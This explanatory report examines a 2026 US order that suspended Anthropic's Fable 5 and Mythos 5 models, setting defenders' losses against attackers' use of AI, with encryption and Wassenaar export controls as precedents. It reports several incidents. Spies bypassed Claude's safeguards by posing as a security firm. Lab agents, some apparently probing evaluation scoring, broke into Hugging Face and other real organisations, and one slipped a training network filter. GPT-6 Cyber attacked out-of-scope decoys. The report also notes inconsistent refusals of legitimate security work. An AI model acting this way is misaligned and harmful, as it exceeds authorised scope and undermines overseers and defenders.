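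Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites, is the other common example. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme dated 22 May, gives a figure of 2,000 bugs for Cloudflare, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives no total but describes more precisely what the model added. The company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. Other frontier models in the same harness found "a fair number" of the same bugs but tended to stop after describing a flaw, without establishing whether an attacker could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit and run it to prove that it worked.

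Cloudflare's experience is consistent with Epoch AI's view that Mythos's lead was clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws. A defender who has to switch to another model would still find many flaws but would take longer to work out which ones matter. Cloudflare's experience also supports the officials' fears, because an attacker wants a working exploit chain even more than a defender does.

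Cloudflare also found that Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work, even though it lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. The refusals were inconsistent. The model declined to examine one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals could not serve as a complete safety boundary. They would therefore have done little to stop an intruder who obtained a partner's access, which makes vetting the partners more important.

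### The totals for Project Glasswing

Anthropic reported in its update that after one month, about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners told the company that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic withheld most of the details, with good reason, to protect users of unpatched software, but outsiders therefore cannot check the total.

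By 22 May, Anthropic's search of over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of those serious findings. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws and 1,094 as high or critical. The serious findings were therefore usually real flaws, but more than a third of those examined were either not flaws or less severe than the model had rated them.

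Maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, disagreed with the model even more often. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Among findings with both ratings available, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 202 repaired flaws in the ledger, when Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained before the order that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Neither critic denies that the models find real flaws.

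Maintainers patched flaws far more slowly than they were found. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, and maintainers had patched 97, according to dashboard figures quoted by the security project Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the totals had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 patched, including flaws found by other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

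This backlog limits how much the suspension could have harmed open-source software in June. Between the two dates, maintainers patched 532 of the reported flaws, an average of about 58 every eighteen days. Many of the flaws they patched during the suspension were probably ones that Anthropic had reported before it began, and hundreds of confirmed serious flaws were already waiting to be reported. A pause in discovery would have left fewer flaws in the backlog, but it would have delayed few repairs at first.

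Companies that fix their own code can act faster, so losing a model could hurt them sooner. But they were also benefiting a lot from models the order did not cover. Anthropic reports that customers of its code-scanning product used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

### What the suspension took from defenders

Mozilla, Cloudflare and the other partners achieved these results with Mythos Preview before the order. They had used its successor, Mythos 5, for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it. If they could still use Mythos Preview, which Lutnick's letter did not name, they lost only what Mythos 5 added. Otherwise, any partner whose engineers were repairing flaws as fast as the model found them, as Mozilla's were in April, lost much more.

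Few organisations were in that position. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 200 had access to Mythos. But their software is very widely used, so a delay at one of them could affect far more people than its own staff and customers.

Everyone else had only Fable 5, a poor substitute for Mythos 5 in security work because Anthropic passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. A security team whose requests were always flagged would have received answers from Opus 4.8 both before and during the suspension. Other teams lost only the help that the safeguards had allowed through. That help had some value, since Anthropic says it wants defenders to be able to scan their own code and does not intend to block all security work. The 271 Firefox flaws do not measure what defenders lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn, because they were found with a different model.

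Part of the loss continued after the suspension ended, because the restored Fable 5 refuses more of the coding and debugging that Luta Security calls "the daily work of defense". Those extra refusals count as a harm of the order to the same extent that the new classifier counts as a benefit.

### Which models attackers used

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers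 got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing its own defences.

The case supports both sides of the argument. A capable state group chose an American hosted model over an open-weight one, and the provider could see the group's activity and stop it. But this happened almost nine months before Fable 5 existed, so withdrawing the newest model would not have denied the group the tool it used.

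Anthropic's later records support the same conclusion. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all before it released any Mythos-class model to the public. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found that attackers mostly used the company's models to speed up familiar methods, without gaining new offensive abilities from them.

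Google's reports cover a wider range of attackers because the company also investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that used AI in live operations. By February 2026, some malware was requesting new code from Google's Gemini models while it ran, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026).

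In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool, but the attacker needed a valid login first. Google inferred that AI had been used from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used Gemini and could not name the model they had used.

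| Case | Reported | Model | How the attackers reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | November 2025 | Claude | Hosted |
| 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse | 2026 | Claude | Hosted |
| Search for flaws in router software by the group UNC2814 | May 2026 | Gemini | Hosted |
| PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones | May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Hosted |
| Zero-day exploit for an administration tool | May 2026 | Unidentified, probably not Gemini | Unknown |
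| AI agents used against a Japanese technology company | May 2026 | Not named | Unknown |

The table cannot give a reliable estimate of how often attackers choose hosted models over open-weight ones. Anthropic sees misuse of Claude and Google sees misuse of Gemini, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no account for a provider to monitor or ban. Hosted models would therefore dominate these records even if most attackers had stopped using them.

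Google did find one sign that attackers value hosted models. They were paying for anonymous access to premium models through intermediaries, and using automated sign-ups to replace banned accounts and exploit free trials. They would probably not do this if a free downloadable model worked as well. The finding also favours shutting a model down for everyone over banning individual accounts, because a new account does not restore access to a model that the provider has switched off. However, the same attackers could open accounts for another model, and PROMPTSPY, which ran on a small, cheap version of Gemini, shows that some attackers do not need a very capable one.

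Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the suspension. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, according to CyberScoop (2026). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and said that they were not typical misuse, according to the Associated Press story carried by WDBO. These cases therefore cannot show whether misuse fell in the second half of June.

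### Effects during the eighteen days

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the suspension changed the number of attacks, the speed of repairs or customers' choice of model. The available figures cover longer periods. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities newly known to have been exploited between January and June, and the suspension took up about a tenth of that time. The security company Rapid7 (2026) published figures for April to June, and the suspension took up a fifth of that period.

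Even a daily count of newly exploited vulnerabilities might not have shown whether the order had an effect. At the average rate in Garrity's data, about 49 would appear in eighteen days, and chance alone could put the number between roughly 35 and 63. The order would have had to change the number by more than a quarter before anyone could distinguish its effect from chance. Harm from missed repairs would also appear late, because the median time in Garrity's data from a vulnerability's publication to evidence of its exploitation was 80 days. A flaw left open in June might not appear in the records until September.

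Garrity's figures are more useful for estimating h, the number of attacks that each extra repair prevents. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI, and one of the 126 published vulnerabilities that he traced to Anthropic's programme. If each exploited flaw led to a single successful attack, h would be about 0.013. That is below the break-even value of 0.033 in the earlier invented example, so the order there would have reduced attacks. But attackers normally use a working exploit many times. If they averaged 2.5 successful attacks per exploited flaw, h would reach the break-even value.

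This estimate is very rough. Garrity's vulnerabilities were already public, and maintainers had repaired many of them. Publication warns defenders but also shows attackers where to look, so undisclosed flaws may be more or less likely to be exploited. More of the 1,061 may also be exploited later. Still, the data suggest that most repairs prevent no attack and a few prevent many, so the harm from an interruption depends heavily on which flaws defenders miss.

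Anthropic's ledger might eventually show whether the company's own search for flaws slowed down. The company did not update the ledger between 22 May and late August, but it now publishes a discovery date for every flaw it has reported, so an outsider could compare the second half of June with the weeks on either side. The comparison would need some care because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered some of its totals in November after finding duplicates, and some dates may show when staff logged a flaw rather than when the model found it. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners found in their own software.

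Only opinions are on record about how customers reacted. Bloomberg Government reported on 16 June that Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official now at FTI Consulting, expected "some frustration that we seem to have slowed this down". In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. No one has tested whether customers moved to Chinese suppliers, as Woodward feared. That would require usage figures from before, during and after the suspension, which model providers and cloud companies have.

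On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that some NSA units could no longer use the model. They lost access because of a separate dispute over government procurement from Anthropic, so the loss does not count as damage from the export controls, though both happened in the same month.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Researchers did measure the effects of an earlier withdrawal. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data because of privacy concerns unrelated to cyberattacks. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. As in June 2026, a provider cut off a whole group of users with almost no notice, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

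In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) collected the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in output after Italy lost access to ChatGPT with the change over the same period in other European countries, where it stayed available. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all the countries alike. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

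They also tested whether Italians were getting round the block. To estimate what would have happened without the block, they built a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had matched the real one beforehand. Google searches for circumvention tools rose significantly above that estimate, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The quick recovery in output is therefore consistent with users regaining access to ChatGPT.

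The economists' later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found a less clear effect on productivity. It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that, after ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, experienced programmers there did less of their routine work, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. It would therefore be unwise to assume from the first study that any sudden withdrawal halves defenders' output.

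Italy's rise in circumvention also applies only partly to Fable 5. Italians could reach ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country, but this would not have worked for Fable 5 because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. Users in June had to choose another model or wait. If Anthropic had blocked only foreign customers, as the order required, the Italian experience suggests that some would have disguised their location within days. The attackers whom officials wanted to keep out would have had among the strongest reasons to do so.

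### Break-ins by the laboratories' own agents

Some of the most serious AI intrusions of 2026 involved no customer. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). Those agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

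Anthropic had similar failures. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

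These incidents strengthen the case that frontier models can do real damage and should be kept from criminals. But a ban on customer access would not have prevented any of them, because the models were running in tests and training. Even under the June order, Anthropic's American staff could have kept testing Mythos 5 with the same faulty configuration while every customer was locked out.

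## What earlier controls on encryption and hacking tools achieved

Without a measurement of the June order's effect, some of its opponents argued from history. Peter Swire told Scientific American that the order resembled the US government's fight over encryption in the 1990s. Katie Moussouris cited the same fight and a 2013 international agreement to control hacking tools, which she later helped renegotiate.

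### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1954 the US government put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside weapons, because almost all the buyers were military. It kept the rule when banks, and later ordinary computer users, began to need encryption.

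According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on access to frontier AI, officials argued that strong encryption would let adversaries communicate in secret. In 1992 the NSA made a deal with the software industry that let companies easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits. For RSA, a method that browsers use to set up a secure connection, the limit was 512 bits. RSA keys need to be longer because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number into two primes, which is faster than trying every key. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Attack of the week* (2015), calls the 512-bit limit "a compromise between dumb and dumber". In theory, the NSA could break such a key but businesses could still rely on it.

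Netscape therefore offered two editions of its early web browser. The US edition used 128-bit keys and RSA keys that were typically at least 1,024 bits. The International Edition used 40-bit keys and 512-bit RSA keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a home computer of 2004 could try them all in under two weeks.

The government loosened its encryption export rules in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery", a back door for reading the data. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had a $250,000 machine that could break a 56-bit key. In 1999 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and in 2000 it removed most of the remaining limits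 on commercial software.

The US government had also made exceptions for approved users, much as Commerce did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Banks could obtain a special certificate that switched a customer's exported browser to 128-bit encryption. In 1999 online merchants, insurers and healthcare organisations also became eligible.

There is some evidence that the controls worked for a time. Getting the US edition of Netscape's browser was enough trouble that most people, even Americans, used the International Edition, whose encryption a well-equipped agency could break. It is not publicly known how much useful intelligence the NSA gained from this.

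The export controls did much less to stop people who wanted strong encryption from getting it. PGP, a free encryption program by Phil Zimmermann, had been on the internet since 1991. Green notes that foreigners could easily get around the address checks on Netscape's download page, use foreign open-source code or write their own. Some American companies, including RSA Security, hired developers abroad because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

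Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, which is fair if the aim was to deny strong encryption to determined adversaries. The June order faced the same problem, since it had to stop determined people to be useful. Their conclusion is too simple if the aim of the earlier controls was to keep ordinary foreign traffic readable, because an intelligence agency can learn a good deal from careless people.

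### FREAK and Logjam

A browser and a web server begin a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher suite, a set of encryption methods and key sizes. Because American servers had to work with both editions of the browser, the designers of the web's security protocol included weak "export" suites alongside the strong ones. After the rules changed, modern browsers stopped offering the export suites, but many servers still accepted them.

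In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced an attack called FREAK. It requires an attacker who can intercept and alter traffic between a user and a website, for instance by controlling a Wi-Fi network. The attack has four steps:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA, and the attacker changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
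3. The browser should reject a key of a kind it did not request, but a bug in several browsers made them accept it.
4. The attacker factors the key, recovers the secret that protects the connection, and can then read or change everything that passes.

Factoring one export key took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing. That would be slow and costly for a single visit, but a common type of server created one key at start-up and reused it until the next restart, so an attacker who had factored the key could break into many connections. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website.

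Logjam, which many of the same researchers announced two months later, exploited Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on a key. The browser and server share a large prime number *p* and a smaller number *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*. The server does the same with its own secret, *b*. Each side then calculates the remainder for *g*ᵃᵇ, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper would have to work backwards from one of these remainders to *a* or *b*, which is impractical if *p* is long enough. The export rules limited *p* to 512 bits.

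Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, explain that most of the work of breaking such a connection depends only on the prime *p*. They spent a week of computing on each of two common primes and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular domains, 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of those two primes.

FREAK depended on faulty browsers, but Logjam used a flaw in the TLS protocol itself. The server's signature covers the numbers it sends but not the name of the cipher suite. An attacker could therefore request the export suite, which used short primes, and pass the server's reply to the browser as if it belonged to an ordinary suite. The major browsers have since stopped accepting primes that short.

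Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers exposed to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) published figures for Logjam.

| Servers | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure websites among the top million domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
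| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not reported |
| Mail servers using SMTP with encryption | Not reported | Not reported | 14.8% |

The 36.7% figure fell quickly because most of the sites counted in it appeared to belong to content delivery networks, companies that serve web pages for many customers. A few of these companies could fix many sites at once.

These percentages measure exposure, not how many people lost data, and a FREAK attacker also needed a victim with a faulty browser. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that the 1990s controls "sparked a wildfire of global exploitation", but she gives no figures. The published research on FREAK and Logjam describes demonstrations by researchers, not widespread theft.

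Adrian and colleagues make a more careful criticism, which their evidence supports. They say officials intended only the NSA to be able to break keys of the export sizes, but two decades of better algorithms and faster computers gave many others the same ability. The weak cipher suites stayed in software after the legal limit ended, and the extra complexity left systems vulnerable for decades.

### The controls on intrusion software

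The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 states, founded in 1996 to succeed COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each enforces the lists through its own laws. In December 2013, they added hacking tools to the lists after reports that companies had sold spying software to repressive governments.

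The new text defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that it would run instructions from outside. The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, including technical information, and the systems used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with it, but not intrusion software itself.

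This control on information caused most of the trouble for defenders. A working exploit that gets past a computer's protections can easily meet the definition of intrusion software, so an explanation of how to build one counts as technology for developing it. Researchers who report a serious flaw often send such an explanation to the software's maker, which may be in another country. People who respond to break-ins also send colleagues abroad samples of malicious code and notes on how it works, often within hours. Moussouris says the original wording would have required export licences for this urgent sharing.

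It also created a perverse incentive to publish flaws. Export rules generally exempt published information, so a researcher could have revealed a flaw publicly without a licence but might have needed one to warn the manufacturer privately.

In May 2015 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that later handled the June order, published a draft rule to put the controls into US law. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. Security companies, software makers and researchers sent hundreds of comments, many of which warned that the rule would obstruct legitimate research and repairs. BIS shelved the draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the text.

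In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. BIS published a rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. It created an exception that lets companies export many cybersecurity tools without applying for a licence, but kept restrictions on exports to certain countries and government users.

In a post for Luta Security, Moussouris describes the original language as "threatening catastrophic delays for defenders". The delays remained only a threat in the United States, where the 2013 wording never took effect. The episode is therefore good evidence that a broad definition can unintentionally cover defenders' work, but weaker evidence of how much harm follows. Moussouris also does not discuss whether the controls had the benefit of keeping any spying software from repressive governments.

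The public draft let defenders object before the rule applied to them, a chance Anthropic's customers did not have in June. But Commerce exempted its first group of defenders after two weeks, while the Wassenaar members took four years to amend their text and BIS took almost eight to produce a lasting rule.

### How far the comparisons apply to a suspended model

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to encryption before the June order. It listed four similarities: both are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. It suggested that governments might by default control AI much as they had controlled encryption, and cited the Wassenaar controls on encryption and network security tools as a warning.

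AI's hardware needs are now less like those of encryption in the 1990s. Anyone with a personal computer could run strong encryption then, but the largest AI models need expensive machines. Anthropic could cut off access to Fable 5 because it was a hosted model.

The purposes also differed. Officials in the 1990s wanted exported products to be breakable, so the policy was meant to weaken users' defences. In June, officials wanted to keep an attack tool from the wrong people, and the harm to defenders was a side effect. This makes the Wassenaar episode the closer precedent, although Swire and Moussouris both drew comparisons with the encryption controls as well.

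FREAK and Logjam are particularly poor guides to the effects of a suspension. Both attacks were possible because companies had shipped weakened encryption that stayed in other people's software after the law changed. Suspending a model leaves nothing comparable behind. The nearest equivalent is Fable 5's stricter classifier, and Moussouris argues that "echoes" of the controls remain in its refusals. She adds that other American developers now face pressure to adopt oversensitive filters so that the government does not single them out. If she is right, the order could hinder defenders for much longer than 18 days. But Anthropic can relax a filter for all its users at once, whereas the owners of millions of servers each had to switch off the weakened encryption.

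The comparison with encryption is strongest where substitutes are plentiful. Foreigners in the 1990s could use free code that was as good as the American products, so the export limits mostly affected people who did not look for it. Attackers in June seem to have had similar substitutes when working on the flaws in Amazon's report, but not when building complete attacks.

A shutdown also affects people who ignore the law, so criminals lost Fable 5 too when Anthropic switched it off. By contrast, a criminal who wanted to send a hacking tool abroad in 2015 was unlikely to apply for a licence, so the proposed rule would have mainly burdened honest researchers. Moussouris's conclusion that overcontrolling dual-use technology "only weakens your own side" therefore does not follow from her two precedents.

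None of these specialists rejects the comparison with encryption outright, but Woodward and Rogoyski apply it mainly to open-weight models. They also observe that COCOM restricted "machines and blueprints", while the June order restricted access to a running service. They describe this as a move from controlling things to controlling relationships.

Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a parallel for a service that one country controls. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make even allies build their own systems.

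By this reasoning, the suspension's short length matters less than the chance of another one, which Commerce left open. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The parallel with satellites is imperfect because a satellite system takes many years and a great deal of public money to build, while a government can download an open-weight model in a day. Leaving an American provider is therefore easier, but the replacement is less capable.

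Woodward and Rogoyski accept that trade-off. They advise governments outside the United States and China to keep copies of open-weight models, and the computers to run them, as a fallback for essential services. A hospital with this fallback could keep scanning its software during another American suspension, though its model might miss attack routes that a stronger one would find.

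## Limiting access by user and monitoring use

The fallback that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend prepares a hospital for losing access to an American model. Access tiers could make such losses less common. Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted security teams the full cyber abilities of their models, sell everyone else a filtered version, and monitor both for misuse. If this works, a provider can cut off one suspected attacker without disconnecting other customers.

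### From application to revocation

OpenAI calls its vetting programme Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak Access. OpenAI restricts it to authorised defensive work and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is the ordinary tier for defenders. Daybreak Red covers exploit development and penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission. An applicant goes through these steps:

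1. The applicant describes its security skills, the defensive work it has in mind and the account it will use. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, but OpenAI warns that approval is not automatic.
2. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity and weighs the risks, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen other people's security.
3. The applicant secures its accounts. For the most permissive models, individuals must turn on a stricter login that OpenAI calls Advanced Account Security. Organisations can instead attest that their staff use a login that resists phishing, SecurityBrief UK reports.
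4. An administrator enables access for particular people or projects, who then switch it on for particular requests. If a request to the model GPT-6.1 Terra does not name the programme, OpenAI applies its standard safeguards.
5. OpenAI can later withdraw the permission from a single account, because the model runs on its own computers.

Anthropic has vetted people in a similar way for longer. In May 2025 it wrote that its staff manually checked any user it exempted from an earlier set of classifiers. They looked at whether the user's organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

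These checks establish who an applicant is and how carefully it guards its accounts. They are less reliable for predicting what the applicant will do with the model three months later, so a provider must also be able to revoke access quickly. When Anthropic ended SK Telecom's access, no other partner lost access.

### What the programmes unlock

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI offered three versions of GPT-5.5 when it launched Daybreak. The general public had the standard model. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals, and OpenAI recommended this version for most teams. A smaller group had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was meant for authorised attacks on clients' systems and differed mainly in being trained to refuse even less.

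The current top tier also gives them more ability. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, to selected Daybreak Red customers and said all approved Red customers would get it within weeks. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had already used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model's "Critical" rating is the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework.

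The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse them. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, which summarises OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, against 8 for Astra, but only 90 of 288 FrontierCyber challenges, against Astra's 96. Even so, the release of GPT-6 Cyber changes where the main danger lies. In June the worst fear was a universal jailbreak of the public model. Now someone who steals a working GPT-6 Cyber account might gain more capability than a jailbreak of the public Astra could provide, so vetting has to prevent more harm than it did in June.

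OpenAI has therefore made this tier hard to enter. According to Atom Heart Magazine, the requirements for companies include single sign-on, multi-factor login, managed devices, minimal permissions and limits on sharing access with third parties. Individuals can join only by invitation, and must pass an identity check and a "liveness" check (proof that a real person is in front of the camera), sign a legal attestation and use at least one physical security key. By default, API requests can come only from approved internet addresses.

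Even when a customer has been vetted, the model may break into systems outside its assigned job. OpenAI tested for this using decoy systems. Without explicit safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber broke into a decoy in 0.07% of cases, GPT-5.6 Cyber in 5.51% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 49.5%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. This is a large improvement, as measured by OpenAI's own test. The headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) mentions the aim of keeping research in scope. A customer running 10,000 such jobs on GPT-6 Cyber without the instructions could still expect about seven break-ins to unauthorised systems.

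*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the government required a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models before OpenAI released them more widely in July. Such a delay keeps a new model from attackers for as long as a suspension of the same length would, but it harms defenders less because nobody outside the preview has yet built their work around the model. By November, access was instead divided by ordinary product tiers, with the standard models on general sale and GPT-5.6 Cyber open to every Daybreak Red customer.

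Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more slowly. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got it back first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Project Glasswing continued, and its public count of reported flaws was still rising in November.

| Model | Who gets the cyber abilities | What the public gets | Position by late 2026 |
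|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Fable 5, the same model with classifiers | Restored to US organisations first |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Verified specialists | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | OpenAI has since released two newer cyber models |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview users at first; Daybreak Red for GPT-5.6 Cyber | Nothing until July, then the standard models | GPT-5.6 Cyber open to all of Daybreak Red |
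| GPT-6 Astra | Selected Daybreak Red customers, through GPT-6 Cyber | Astra, which refuses some cyber requests | OpenAI widening access to GPT-6 Cyber; Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a newer Astra, GPT-6.2, from 17 November |

Tiers can also admit the foreign defenders whom the June order shut out. OpenAI says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it has given its cyber models to NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian systems. OpenAI presents the results as a success, and software maintainers outside the company have checked one of them. They assessed 88 possible flaws that ENISA and a partner agency had found with several companies' models, and confirmed 95% as genuine. Under Lutnick's original wording, each of these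 agencies would have needed a licence.

### What the classifiers block

Most people never apply for a tier, so the filters on the public model determine what they can do with it. In July Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
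| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing repairs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

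The second row contains the everyday work of many security professionals. Anthropic accepts this and writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier works from the text of a conversation, which is poor evidence of authorisation, as the spies who posed as a security company showed in 2025. Anthropic therefore expects to block these requests until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". A reliable access tier would let it relax the filter for approved users.

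The rule on finding flaws is hard to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not the very complex ones that normally take a top specialist. To apply this rule perfectly, a classifier would have to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The range of flaws Fable 5 should find also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

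Anthropic handles this uncertainty with its safety margin of probably harmless requests, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Both the reason for the larger margin and its drawback follow from how rare attackers are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public holds a million sessions with the model and that 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that flags 99% of malicious sessions and 4% of harmless ones catches 99 attackers but also flags 39,996 harmless sessions, so only about one flagged session in 400 is malicious. If Anthropic widened the margin until the classifier flagged 6% of harmless sessions, it would interrupt about 20,000 more of them and catch at most one more attacker. That would not be worthwhile if the attacker would have got a routine exploit, but it might be if the attacker would have got a way into a hospital network.

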